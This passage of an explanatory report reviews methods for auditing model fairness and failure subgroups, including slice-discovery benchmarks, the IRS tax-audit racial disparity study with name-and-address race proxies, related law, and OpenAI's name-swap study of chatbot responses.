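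Precision-at-10 can be well above zero by chance. Suppose the target and the other attribute each occur in half the examples, with a correlation of 0.2. Then 40% of examples break the pattern. A tool that returned five random sets of ten would score 0.58 on average, because only the best set counts. The score also depends only on the first ten examples, so a discovered subgroup can score well even if it covers only a small part of the planted one.

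The mix of settings also matters because correlation settings make up 57% of the benchmark. In these shortcut cases, the confusion-table baseline sometimes beat Domino, probably because the errors alone are enough to identify the planted subgroup. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains will mostly miss ill patients without drains and wrongly flag healthy patients with them. Domino's advantage was clearer for rare and noisy-label subgroups in photographs, where its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method.

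Domino also tries to describe each subgroup in words. It averages the embeddings in the subgroup, subtracts the average for the class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. In the photograph settings, the top-ranked phrase out of thousands was the planted subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% of rare, 41% of correlation and 39% of noisy-label cases.

### What planted subgroups can show

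Because researchers know which subgroups they planted, they can count the ones a tool misses. Stanford AI Lab notes that Domino, the best method in the benchmark, missed more than 60% of the coherent subgroups. An auditor who investigates every subgroup Domino reports should therefore expect to have missed others.

We cannot infer from the 36% figure how many unplanted subgroups Domino would find. Every planted subgroup had a gap of more than 10 points and came from an attribute that someone had already thought to annotate. An unplanted subgroup may have a smaller gap or depend on a feature that the embedding barely captures.

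The figure also doesn't measure how many of a tool's reports are true. A trained classifier usually has other weaknesses, and the score doesn't count real subgroups that weren't planted. To deal with this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers. For photographs, they drew predictions with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.4 inside the planted subgroup and 0.75 outside it, and spread the remaining errors at random. Domino's clustering scored 0.57 on these simulated classifiers with CLIP embeddings and about 0.34 with embeddings from an untrained network. But every simulated classifier had a planted gap, so these tests do not measure how often the tool reports a subgroup when there is none to find.

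Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measured false reports as well as misses. They generated images of simple shapes and trained 100 classifiers to detect squares. They gave each classifier one to three weaknesses by mislabelling every training image with certain combinations of features. Because they controlled all the features, they could check that the classifiers were about 99% accurate on everything else. They then planted subgroups, such as elephants with people, in real photographs.

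| Tool | Planted subgroups found (shapes) | False reports (shapes) | Planted subgroups found (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, clusters examples using a two-dimensional map of the classifier's internal values and the classifier's confidence. All four tools found far fewer planted subgroups in photographs than in artificial images, even though the researchers lowered the required overlap from 80% to 50%. Spotlight and Domino also swapped places in the ranking, so a ranking on artificial images may not hold on real ones.

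The tools probably report false subgroups more often than these low rates suggest. The classifiers made almost no errors outside the planted subgroups, so the tools had few other errors to group into a false report. The averages also exclude classifiers in which a tool found no planted subgroup. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate the rate for photographs, because the photograph classifiers may have had real weaknesses that nobody planted.

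The tools also did worse when a classifier had several weaknesses, often because they merged the weaknesses into one subgroup. Real models probably have several, so a benchmark with only one planted subgroup per model may overstate how well the tools work.

### What people conclude from the output

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs without planting any underperforming subgroups. They then tested whether discovery tools help people describe the model's real weaknesses.

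The user study compared Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that showed random images the model had got wrong. Each method produced four sets of images for each of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw 12 sets, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them.

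For each object, participants first saw the model's overall accuracy and 40 random photographs. For each set, they then saw the model's accuracy on the top 20 images and the images themselves, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. They described a group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the images that fit the description and rated how hard the set was to describe. Three people described each set, giving 180 descriptions.

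To check each description, the researchers used CLIP to rank test photographs of the object by how well they matched the text. Without knowing which method had prompted the description, they looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name. They left out descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, leaving 136.

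They tried two other checks. One compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. The other made the same comparison, but used a search that favoured photographs matching the full description over those matching only the object's name.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fit the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct descriptions, main check | 35% | 49% | 73% |
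| Correct descriptions, compared with all photographs | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct descriptions, different search | 48% | 67% | 89% |

In the main check, Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, while PlaneSpot's was not. The test treated each description as independent, although three people had described each set. Even if we count each set only once, Domino's 38-point advantage is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The percentages are much less certain, since Domino's ranges from 53% to 89% depending on the check.

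The check may also have reused images that participants had already seen. Johnson and colleagues describe the matching photographs as a new sample, but they took them from the same test set that the tools had searched, and the paper mentions no step to remove such images. Suppose 10 of the 40 matching photographs were errors that participants had already seen, and the model was 80% accurate on the other 30 and on the comparison sample. Accuracy on the 40 would be 60%, and the description would pass with a 20-point gap even though the model had no special weakness on images that fit it. This reuse could favour Domino in particular, because Domino groups images using CLIP and the check also searches with CLIP. A separate holdout set would have avoided the problem.

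### Why a coherent set can suggest a false description

Participants found the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fit more of the images. But a good fit did not make a description more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was only 0.06. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two tools' sets.

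Plumb and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people, and just as accurate on other photographs of zebras. If there are 200 photographs of zebras with people, the model will get about 20 of them wrong. A tool that looks for similar images with many errors can return exactly those 20, since they all show zebras with people and the model's accuracy on them is 0%. A viewer would naturally conclude that the model fails on zebras with people, because the tool doesn't show the 180 photographs the model got right.

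The set is coherent, since the description fits every image in it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model does worse on everything the description fits, because no gap appears across all the matching photographs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that discovery tools encourage this mistake because the tools are designed to return sets with many errors. They suggest showing users counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but that the model got right.

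People also drew different conclusions from the same images. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the image sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. The results of an audit that relies on one person's description may depend heavily on who that person is, which is another reason to test several candidate descriptions on new data.

### Newer methods use more human knowledge

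Recent methods get better results partly by drawing on more human knowledge. One approach is to ask a person whether selected examples belong to a subgroup. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize members of a subgroup and requested labels for the examples it classified with the least confidence. They used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. The ground truth was a set of subgroups that people had already defined, including comments about women or Christians and comments associated with reactions such as "disagree" or "sad".

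The classifiers used the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, as input. They reached competitive accuracy on several subgroups with 2 to 10% of the membership labels. For the "disagree" subgroup, the best classifier was 85.8% accurate with 250 of the 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal values into many mostly inactive components. Subgroups based on identity were easier to learn than those based on reactions, perhaps because their members share more words.

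These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common the subgroup is. If 80% of comments were outside it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate. The study also reports the highest test accuracy for each setup, which tends to overstate performance on new data. More importantly, it tests whether the method can recover subgroups that people had already defined, and does not report whether the language model performs worse on them. The method could save an auditor a lot of labelling, but only once someone has a subgroup in mind.

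*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the answer from them. The method finds the concepts that most affect the answer in misclassified examples, and clusters those examples by the model's scores for these concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to it.

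The ground truth in each of four image datasets was two known or planted subgroups, such as land birds photographed over water or men with blond hair. The method's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. But the models were trained on concept labels that included the attributes defining these subgroups, such as background and hair colour. The results therefore show that the method can recover a subgroup when someone has labelled the relevant concept, which is easier than finding a subgroup nobody has labelled.

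The method also found clusters that matched no known subgroup, including one in which the model read a handwritten 3 as a 2. Konforti and colleagues assessed these clusters only by examining examples and concepts, so their study does not establish that the gaps persist. Because the method clusters only errors, it is also vulnerable to the zebra problem. In the bird data, for example, "land birds over water" may describe a cluster of errors well, but the model classified about 80% of such birds correctly.

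A third approach, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts with descriptions. It uses a language model to suggest conditions that might cause an object detector to fail, such as "bicycle at night", and adds suggestions based on image captions. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. This comparison includes objects that the detector got right as well as its errors.

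To create the ground truth, three computer vision researchers examined the errors of several models and defined 42 error subgroups, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching individual objects to these subgroups. On the detection subgroups, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the strongest earlier method tested.

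These subgroups come from real failures, so they are more realistic than mislabelled shapes. However, the researchers replaced all predictions outside the 42 subgroups with correct answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but it removes the scattered errors that could mislead a tool in practice. The shape classifiers that Plumb and colleagues trained also lack these errors.

GH-ESD's descriptions also did well. Of the 102, 74% were relevant to a known subgroup, and together they covered 90% of the known subgroups. But the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that had helped write them, and it only had to decide whether a description was related to a known subgroup. Most of the method's success also came from the language model's general knowledge. Suggestions based on that knowledge alone gave a precision-at-10 of 0.62, while those based on the images alone gave 0.21. The method may therefore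 be better at confirming familiar kinds of failure than at finding unexpected ones.

GH-ESD's test for rising errors gives an irrelevant description many chances to pass, because it looks at many ranges of fit scores and uses the steepest slope. The researchers also tried a rank correlation test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and got similar results, which suggests that their benchmark result does not depend on the choice of test.

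They came closest to testing for a persistent gap when they applied one description, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to a separate set of training photographs. Giving more weight to photographs that fit the description raised a standard detection score for bicycles from 28.6 to 33.6, compared with ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs. This suggests that the description is useful beyond the data in which they found it, but they did not test whether giving extra weight to random bicycle photographs would help as much. A more direct test would measure how often the original detector misses partly hidden bicycles in new photographs, compared with fully visible ones.

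## Tax audits when race is not recorded

The discovery tools in the previous section look for groups that nobody has defined. But model auditors often know which group they want to check and lack records of who belongs to it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race, yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated how much more often it audits Black taxpayers than others in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025).

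The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS selected about 780,000 (0.53%) for audit. It measured a gap in audit rates, not error rates. This gap matters because an audit can freeze a low-income family's refund. Chance is a minor concern because the main comparison is between only two groups and the dataset is so large. It is harder to estimate race well enough to measure the gap.

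### From a name and an address to a probability

Elzayn and colleagues start with the share of the population that is Black and update it using a taxpayer's first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G). If B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, Bayes' rule gives the probability *b* that the taxpayer is Black:

b = N₁ / (N₁ + N₀), where Nⱼ = P(F | B=j) · P(S | B=j) · P(G | B=j) · P(B=j)

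Suppose 12% of people are Black, so the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose also that Black people are three times as likely as others to have this taxpayer's first name, twice as likely to have the surname, and five times as likely to live in the neighbourhood. Together, these facts multiply the odds by 30, to 360 to 88, so *b* is about 80%.

Multiplying the three factors assumes they are independent among people of the same race. This is probably false, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The researchers therefore checked the probabilities against recorded race, as described below.

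The researchers took data on the racial make-up of first names from mortgage applications, of surnames from the 2010 census, and of neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people from a census survey. They had all three for 73% of returns and used whatever was available for the rest. For joint returns, they estimated the race of the primary filer. The average *b*, the estimated probability that a filer is Black, was 12.2%, which matches the Census Bureau's estimate of the Black share of the population.

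### Why hard labels can mislead

The simplest next step would be to label everyone with *b* above 50% as Black and compare audit rates, but this would mislabel many taxpayers. In a North Carolina sample with recorded race, the rule correctly labels 68% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people it labels as Black are not. A 90% threshold wrongly labels fewer people as Black but correctly labels only 29% of Black taxpayers.

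Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) show in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why mistakes in guessing people's group do not cancel out. They imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one, with 100 applicants in each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority group, the rates become 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The gap grows because the mislabelled people are exactly those whose outcomes are unusual for their group.

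Chen and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They estimated race from neighbourhood alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. Hard labels exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and a higher threshold exaggerated them further. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who still had a label lived in neighbourhoods where their group was a large majority, and they were approved less often than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere.

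Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead. An applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the other. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in the example, because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood.

Fractional counting is less accurate when treatment differs within neighbourhoods. In a second example, the lender approves the disadvantaged group slightly more often than its neighbours, and the true gap is 10 points. Hard labels give a gap of 46 points, and fractional counting gives about 18. In the mortgage data, fractional counting understated the gaps instead.

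### Two estimates that can bracket the gap

Elzayn and colleagues combine fractional counting with a second estimate that tends to err in the opposite direction. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits a return and 0 if it does not. The *probability-weighted estimate* is the difference between two weighted averages:

D_p = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

The *regression estimate*, D_l, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts Y from *b*. It equals Cov(Y, b) / Var(b) and is the predicted difference in Y between a person who is certainly Black and one who is certainly not, extrapolated from the trend in the data.

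Suppose two areas are the same size. One is 80% Black and has an audit rate of 2%, and the other is 20% Black and has an audit rate of 1%.

- **Probability-weighted:** the estimated rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8% for Black taxpayers and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2% for others, so the gap is 0.6 points.
- **Regression:** the audit rate rises by 1 point as the Black share rises by 0.6, so the slope is 1 / 0.6, or 1.67 points.

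The true gap could be 0.6 or 1.67 percentage points. It is 0.6 points if the IRS audits Black and non-Black neighbours at the same rate. It is 1.67 points if the audit rate depends only on race and not on the area, because the rate must then be 2.33% for Black taxpayers and 0.67% for others.

The paper's bias formulas generalize this. If D is the true gap and the probabilities are accurate, then in a large sample:

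D_p = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D_l = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the formula for D_p is positive if, among people with the same *b*, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The covariance in the formula for D_l is positive if, among people of the same race, audits become more common as *b* rises. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates, with D_p as the lower limit and D_l as the upper. When both are negative, D_l is the lower limit and D_p the upper. When one is positive and the other negative, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, so the true gap lies outside the range between them.

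Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both to be positive. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and unmarried parents may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child. Names and addresses capture this difference only partly, so Black taxpayers would still be audited more than others with the same *b*. Some research finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, which could make audit rates rise with *b* even among people of the same race.

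The two estimates are not independent. The appendix shows that D_p equals D_l multiplied by Var(b) / (b̄(1 − b̄)), where b̄ is the average of *b*. This factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on how well the proxy separates the groups. The estimates therefore always have the same sign, so finding a higher audit rate for Black taxpayers with both is not extra evidence that the rate is higher. The regression estimate can also take impossible values, such as the gap of 250 percentage points in the example of the rich and poor neighbourhoods.

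### What the data allow without assumptions

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, ask what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about these covariances. The auditor has one dataset with outcomes and proxies and another with race and proxies, but none with both race and outcomes. For each area, the auditor therefore knows the share of people who are Black, *b*, and the share whose taxes were audited, *y*, but not the share who are Black and were audited. That last share is at least the larger of 0 and *b* + *y* − 1, and at most the smaller of *b* and *y*.

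In the two-area example, every audited taxpayer could be Black, because each area has far more Black residents than audits. The audit rate would then be 3% for Black taxpayers and zero for others. Every audited taxpayer could instead be non-Black, so the true gap could be anything from −3 to +3 points. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. All the bounds contained the true gap, but they were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. The bounds become narrow only when the proxies predict either race or the outcome very well, as genetic proxies for race did in their study of warfarin doses.

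Elzayn and colleagues report that in the tax data these bounds can't show which group is audited at a higher rate. Their own narrower range therefore depends on the signs of the two covariances, and they could check those signs only with data that record race.

### The gap and the check against recorded race

For 2014, the probability-weighted method gives an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The regression method gives 1.71% and 0.36%. If the true gap lies between the two estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

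To test this, the researchers matched tax returns to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters have reported their race. They found a unique match for 47%, and the main test used about 1.6 million returns. Both covariances were positive (p < 0.01), including when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population. They were also positive among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes.

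The matched data also give the gap directly from recorded race. The table compares it with the national estimates, in percentage points.

| | Probability-weighted, US | Regression, US | Recorded race, North Carolina | Recorded race, reweighted to match US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| EITC claimants | 1.95 | 2.89 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

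The reweighted gap falls inside the estimated range for all taxpayers and for EITC claimants. For taxpayers who don't claim the credit, it is above the range, and one of the two covariances was indistinguishable from zero, so the regression estimate is not a reliable upper limit for them. The researchers give similar warnings about high earners and about married couples who claim the credit jointly. A range that holds for a population may not hold for each part of it.

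The North Carolina sample contains only registered voters whom the researchers could match by name and address. The proxy also uses names and addresses, so it may work unusually well for people who are easy to match. Checks with 2023 voter records from seven southern states gave similar covariances, although match rates were only 17% to 39%. The researchers also cite a separate working paper that confirmed the gap among residents of some tax-subsidized apartments.

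Other checks changed the width of the range more than the conclusion. Neighbourhood alone is a weaker proxy, so it gave a wider range, from 0.70 to 1.74 points. Sampling error in the returns was very small. When the researchers also allowed for errors in the tables of names and neighbourhoods, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.73 to 0.91 points for the probability-weighted estimate and 1.17 to 1.46 points for the regression estimate.

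### Why the system selects more Black taxpayers

The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Their higher claim rate accounts for about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers. Differences in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants account for 70% to 73%, although other reasonable ways of dividing up the overall gap give shares from 32% to 83%.

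About three-quarters of audits of EITC claimants come from a program called the Dependent Database, which uses rules and risk scores to select returns without human review. The program does not use race as an input, but it accounts for 78.5% of the racial gap in audit rates among claimants.

The gap in audit rates does not appear to arise only because Black claimants underreport more tax. Among claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black taxpayers at every level of underreporting. The researchers used 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014 for this comparison, because ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chooses to check.

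They then used the EITC returns in this random sample to simulate other ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants to audit. In some simulations, they ranked returns by the errors auditors found, which no tax authority could know beforehand. In others, they ranked returns by the predictions of a model trained on information available before an audit. All the rates are probability-weighted estimates.

| How the system selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
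|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most underreported tax of any kind, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the system looks for. A search for overclaimed credits mostly finds people who wrongly claimed a child. An estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns contain this error, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. A search for all underreported tax mostly finds people who hid business income, and those who hid the most were disproportionately non-Black.

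Imperfect prediction seems to widen the gap, which is 1.1 points when the simulation uses the credits people actually overclaimed and about 1.75 points when it uses predictions of them. Missing data may be one reason. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who can claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

These simulations are the least certain part of the study. The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the credit model is a stand-in for it, although it produces a gap close to the real one. The North Carolina check covered only real audits. The covariances could have different signs under another selection rule, and the true gap might then lie outside the two estimates.

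With the prediction models, changing the objective would also raise the share of selected returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. The estimated annual cost of the audits would rise from $13 million to $134 million, and the underreported tax they detect would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. The researchers conclude that the IRS could reduce the gap and find more unpaid tax, but that it would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term.

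### Can several weak proxies replace recorded labels?

The tax study needed a sample with recorded race to check its assumptions. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue that an auditor who combines three inaccurate proxies does not need such a sample.

Errors in a proxy for race usually shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and the proxy identifies 70% of each correctly, with errors unrelated to the outcome. Each group labelled by the proxy is then 70% one race and 30% the other, so the measured gap is 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3) times the true gap. An auditor who knew the proxy's error rates could divide the measured gap by 0.4 to recover the true one.

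An auditor with three proxies for group membership can work out their error rates without any true labels. With two groups, the three proxies can give eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns sum to one, so only seven are independent. This matches the number of unknowns: the size of one group and two error rates for each proxy. Zhu and colleagues prove that the corrected gap is exact if every proxy is better than guessing and the proxies' errors are independent of one another within each true group.

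The independence condition is difficult to meet. A test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, used three models that infer race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. Because all three relied on names, they were likely to misclassify the same people. The table shows the error in the estimated gap between Black and non-Black defendants across seven prediction models, as a share of the true gap of about 20 points.

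| Method | Error as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|
| Proxy labels, uncorrected | 41% to 51% |
| Probability-weighted | 58% to 67% |
| Corrected, error rates estimated separately for each prediction | 15% to 45% |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for everyone | 11% to 31% |

The correction helps but is far from exact. The proof covers the version with separate error rates, which did slightly worse than no correction for two of the seven models. The better-performing version assumes that, among people of the same true race, a proxy's errors do not depend on the model's prediction. Zhu and colleagues say their method avoids this assumption. A similar assumption failed in the mortgage data, where applicants whose race was easiest to infer had different outcomes from other members of their group.

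Their results on celebrity photographs are better, but for that test they created weak proxies by adding random noise to a strong one, which makes the errors closer to independent. Using three proxies can therefore reduce the error when labels are unavailable, but testing the assumptions behind the method takes other data, such as a modest sample with recorded labels.

### Privacy and groups without a proxy

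Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies partly because a poor guess reveals less about a person. Combining guesses weakens this protection. If three independent proxies are each 70% accurate for two groups of equal size, they are right about 93% of the time when all three agree. Anyone who has all three guesses can therefore identify many people's group with some confidence.

Elzayn and colleagues protected privacy by restricting access. Treasury economists handled the names and addresses and gave the other researchers anonymized results. The match to voter records took place in a separate, firewalled system, and the analysis excluded information on voting and political party. An auditor needs individual probabilities only to calculate the totals and can delete them afterward.

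Many groups have no good proxy. Names and addresses work for race in the United States because its neighbourhoods are segregated and the government publishes the tables needed to estimate race from them, but they carry much less information about disability or sexual orientation. Even for race, the tax study had to count multiracial people as non-Black because of how the source data classify them.

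With a weak proxy, the two estimates differ greatly. Suppose a group makes up 52% of one area and 48% of another of equal size, with audit rates of 1.6% and 1.4%. The probability-weighted estimate is 0.008 percentage points and the regression estimate is 5 percentage points. Reporting only the first would suggest equal treatment, even though the proxy was too weak to detect a difference. The next section covers changing the name in a request and comparing the responses, which doesn't require estimating anyone's group.

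### The law on collecting and inferring sensitive data

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are home loans, for which lenders must request some of this information, and voluntary tests of a lender's own compliance. Researchers therefore test proxies for these characteristics on mortgages, and audits of credit cards and car loans have to rely on the proxies.

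The rule limits what lenders can ask, but it does not ban estimating race to check for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses in a case against Ally Bank over car loans. Kallus and colleagues report that the case ended in a $98 million settlement. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may not use such estimates to decide on applications. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed that Regulation B no longer impose liability for disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a policy that appears neutral. The change would remove one of the main legal reasons for lenders to measure gaps between groups.

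European Union law restricts the use of sensitive data more broadly. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Using a proxy does not necessarily avoid this, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. In that case, the name of a person's partner could reveal the person's sexual orientation.

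Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, withhold it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

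In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a, which would also cover organizations that use AI systems, as well as systems and models that are not high-risk. Proposals can change before adoption, so an auditor who plans to rely on the US or EU rules should check the official text in force.

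## Chatbots that respond to names and cultural cues

An auditor who does not know which groups a chatbot's users belong to can send the chatbot two requests that differ only in a cue associated with a group. In this *matched-pair* design, the auditor might send the same request once from a user called Ashley and once from a user called Anthony. If responses to the two names differ by more than repeated responses to the same name do, the name caused the difference. Unlike in the tax audits, it doesn't matter how accurately a name predicts someone's race, because the auditor is testing how the name changes the model's responses.

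### How OpenAI swapped users' names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) used this design to test six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. OpenAI first released the results in October 2024, so they don't cover later models.

"First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it helps judge, such as a job applicant. Many earlier tests asked models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. When the researchers mixed 18,900 such prompts with 18,900 real chats, a clustering algorithm separated the two sets almost perfectly. Results from decision tests may therefore not apply to ordinary chats.

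The researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new responses while varying the user's stored name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. They used 30 common US names to study gender and lists of names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women to study race. They removed messages that revealed the user's own name, gender or race.

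The language model GPT-4o sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter, across nine domains, such as employment. About a third of the messages fit one of the tasks. GPT-4o also compared the responses, partly so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

### Separating stereotypes from chance

Chatbots usually give a different response each time, so a single pair of responses is weak evidence that a user's name made a difference. One message in the study asked for simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time when the user was named Anthony and about half the time when the user was named Ashley.

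Suppose a rater sees a harmful stereotype whenever Ashley gets education projects and Anthony gets engineering projects. That happens in 47.5% of random pairs (50% × 95%). The reverse, with engineering for Ashley and education for Anthony, happens in 2.5% (50% × 5%). Eloundou and colleagues define the harmful-stereotype score as the first rate minus the second, which is 45% here. If Ashley and Anthony each got both kinds of project half the time, each rate would be 25% and the score would be zero.

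The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair, if either, would be a harmful stereotype if a woman received it and a man received the other. They did not tell GPT-4o which name had produced which response. When they had done so in early trials, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They also replaced names in the responses with a placeholder, and they ran each comparison in both orders because GPT-4o tended to favour one position.

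For GPT-4o-mini, the study's main model, average scores for gender were a fraction of 1% in every domain. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), gives an overall rate of around 0.1%, and up to about 1% in some domains on older models. Rates were highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models and for story writing among the tasks.

These rates are small, but chance does not explain them. If names had no effect, reverse stereotypes would be about as common as stereotypes, but across the 66 tasks they were only about a tenth as common.

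An average also gives a stereotype in a story the same weight as one in medical advice. *HALF* (2025), an evaluation of eight language models, weights results by how much harm a biased response could do in each of nine areas of use. No model was consistently fair across areas. Models that reason at length before answering did better in medical decision support but worse in education, a difference that a single average could hide.

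### Checking the ratings against people

To test whether people agreed with GPT-4o, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate about 50 pairs of responses for each comparison. Forty people rated each pair, 20 from each of the two groups being compared.

| Names compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and average human rating | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.86 | 90% |
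| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. This is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also agreed less with people on race, and may have missed stereotypes that people would notice. As a rater, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69 with people on Hispanic and white names, twice that of GPT-4o.

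Even for gender, the human check covers only about 50 pairs. The researchers chose these pairs to span a range of ratings, whereas almost all pairs from ordinary chats contain no stereotype. The check therefore supports GPT-4o's judgment of clear cases better than it supports the 0.1% rate.

### Proposing differences in words, then testing them

A rater that looks only for harmful stereotypes will miss other differences. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to propose candidates in four steps:

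1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads seven messages at a time, each with one response for a female name and one for a male name. It lists any difference that occurs more than once, in at most six words, without knowing what distinguishes the two sets.
2. **Merge.** It turns the differences into questions, such as which model uses simpler language, and removes duplicates.
3. **Label.** It answers every question for every pair of responses.
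4. **Test.** The researchers keep a difference if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of differences tested.

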